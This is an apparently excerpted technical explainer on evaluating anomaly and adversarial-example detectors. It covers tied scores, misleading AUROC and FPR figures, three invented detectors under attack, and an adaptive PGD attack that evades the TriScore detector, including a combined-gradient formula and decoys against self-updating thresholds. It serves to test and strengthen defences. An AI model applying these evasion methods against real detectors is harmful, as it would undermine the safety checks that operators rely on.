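Song and Lee studied vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture. If the anomaly score is the model's answer, many pictures get the same score. A score based on the probabilities of the possible answers has far fewer ties. On MVTec AD, it raised the average TPR at an FPR of 1% from 35% to 61%. Most of the improvement came from breaking ties, and a better threshold couldn't achieve the same gain. For yes-or-no answers, even an oracle cut-off between "yes" and "no" left a gap of up to 17 points on the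 main metrics.

The share of anomaly–normal pairs with tied scores is a better warning sign than the number of distinct scores. In one of Song and Lee's tests, more precise arithmetic raised the number of distinct scores from 137 to 65,885, but the AUROC rose by only 0.01 points on a 100-point scale. The extra scores probably separated inputs that were already close together.

Histograms of the scores, drawn separately for normal inputs and anomalies, show the size of the gap between them, which AUROC does not measure. If normal inputs score below 3, the AUROC is 1.0 whether the anomalies score 3.01 or 10. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for this difference by combining the separation at many thresholds within a practical range. The gap matters even more under attack, because an attacker can hide an anomaly that scores 3.01 by lowering its score only slightly.

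Finally, the researcher reports the TPR at a stated low FPR and the share of inputs that the attacker altered. Cisco's rule of 16/p gives the number of normal test inputs needed to measure that FPR.

### Three invented detectors

In a hypothetical run of the protocol, three detectors each receive 10,000 normal inputs and 10 anomalies. Before the attack, each catches all 10 anomalies at an FPR of 1%.

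- An attack on the shifted detector raises every score by the same amount. Each anomaly still scores higher than 99.5% of normal inputs.
- An attack on the saturated detector pushes 400 normal inputs to the maximum score, which all the anomalies already had. None of these inputs had raised an alarm before.
- An attack on the inverted detector lowers the anomalies' scores until they are below 97% of normal scores.

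The refitted threshold is the 99th percentile of all the attacked scores, and the oracle has to keep the FPR at or below 1%.

| | Shifted | Saturated | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs altered | All | 4% of normal inputs | All anomalies |
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Anomaly–normal pairs that tie | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Original threshold: FPR | 60% | 5% | 1% |
| Original threshold: TPR | 100% | 100% | 0% |
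| Refitted threshold: FPR | 0.9% | 0% | 1% |
| Refitted threshold: TPR | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle threshold: TPR | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Misleading number | FPR of 60% | AUROC of 0.98 | FPR of 1% |

The shifted detector's ranking is intact, so a new threshold, set without labels, fully restores detection. Someone who saw only the FPR at the original threshold would wrongly conclude that the detector was ruined.

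The saturated detector has an excellent AUROC, as did another invented detector, whose AUROC was 0.95 after the flood. But the refitted threshold equals the maximum score, so no score can exceed it. The problem is visible in the tied pairs and in the spike at the top of the histogram.

The inverted detector raises as many false alarms as before, so an operator who watches only the alarms would probably notice nothing. Its accuracy is also high, at 98.9%, because anomalies are so rare. Its AUROC of 0.03 does show the failure, but if the AUROC had already been that low on clean data, the attack wouldn't have been the cause.

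### Letting the attacker respond

These results assume that the attacker doesn't react to the defence. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) is a good example of how to test against one who does. TriScore looks for images that might mislead an image classifier. It combines three signals: how strong the classifier's evidence is, how close its decision is to changing, and whether its answer is stable when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores on held-out normal images, so TriScore flags about 5% of them.

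In the main tests, the attacks tried only to fool the classifier. For the adaptive test, Gursoy and Mansard gave the attacker full knowledge of TriScore. The attacker wants to increase the classifier's error L and lower the anomaly score S at the same time, and so follows the combined direction:

∇L/‖∇L‖ − λ·∇S/‖∇S‖

Dividing each gradient by its length puts the two aims on the same scale, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. The attack runs 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. It succeeds if the classifier is wrong and TriScore raises no alarm. The table shows the success rate on four classifiers.

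| Classifier | λ = 0 (not adaptive) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 96% | 95% | 71% | 26% | 24% |
| RegNet | 45% | 97% | 97% | 87% | 18% | 15% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33% | 82% | 87% | 81% | 25% | 20% |
| Swin-T | 16% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 31% | 22% |

Gursoy and Mansard conclude that TriScore isn't robust against an attacker who knows how it works. They needed to try several values of λ to show this. Testing only λ = 2 would have given an attack success rate of 26% on ResNet-50, lower than without any adaptation, and might have made the detector look safe. At such high values, the attack probably gives so much weight to evading the detector that it often fails to fool the classifier.

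The results at λ = 0 probably exaggerate how well TriScore handles ordinary attacks. On Swin-T, the attack's 16% success rate suggests that TriScore caught most of the altered images, assuming the attack nearly always fooled the classifier. But in a separate test with ten ordinary attacks, TriScore caught only 6.8% of the altered images at the same FPR. Adapting an attack to the detector may therefore raise its success rate by less than the jump from 16% to 99% suggests.

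Gursoy and Mansard didn't reset the threshold after the adaptive attack. To test recalibration, a researcher would refit the threshold, tell the attacker the new value, and run the attack again with a new search for the best λ. A stricter threshold may force the attacker to put more weight on hiding, which might change the best λ. If the threshold updates itself from recent inputs, the attacker should also know the update rule and be able to send decoys before the real attack.

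The rounds continue until the TPR and FPR hardly change. In each round, the researcher should keep whichever version of each input is most damaging, counting the unaltered input as one of the versions. This prevents a weak attack from making a detector look better under attack than on clean data, as happened with PatchGuard on capsules and COBRA on carpets.
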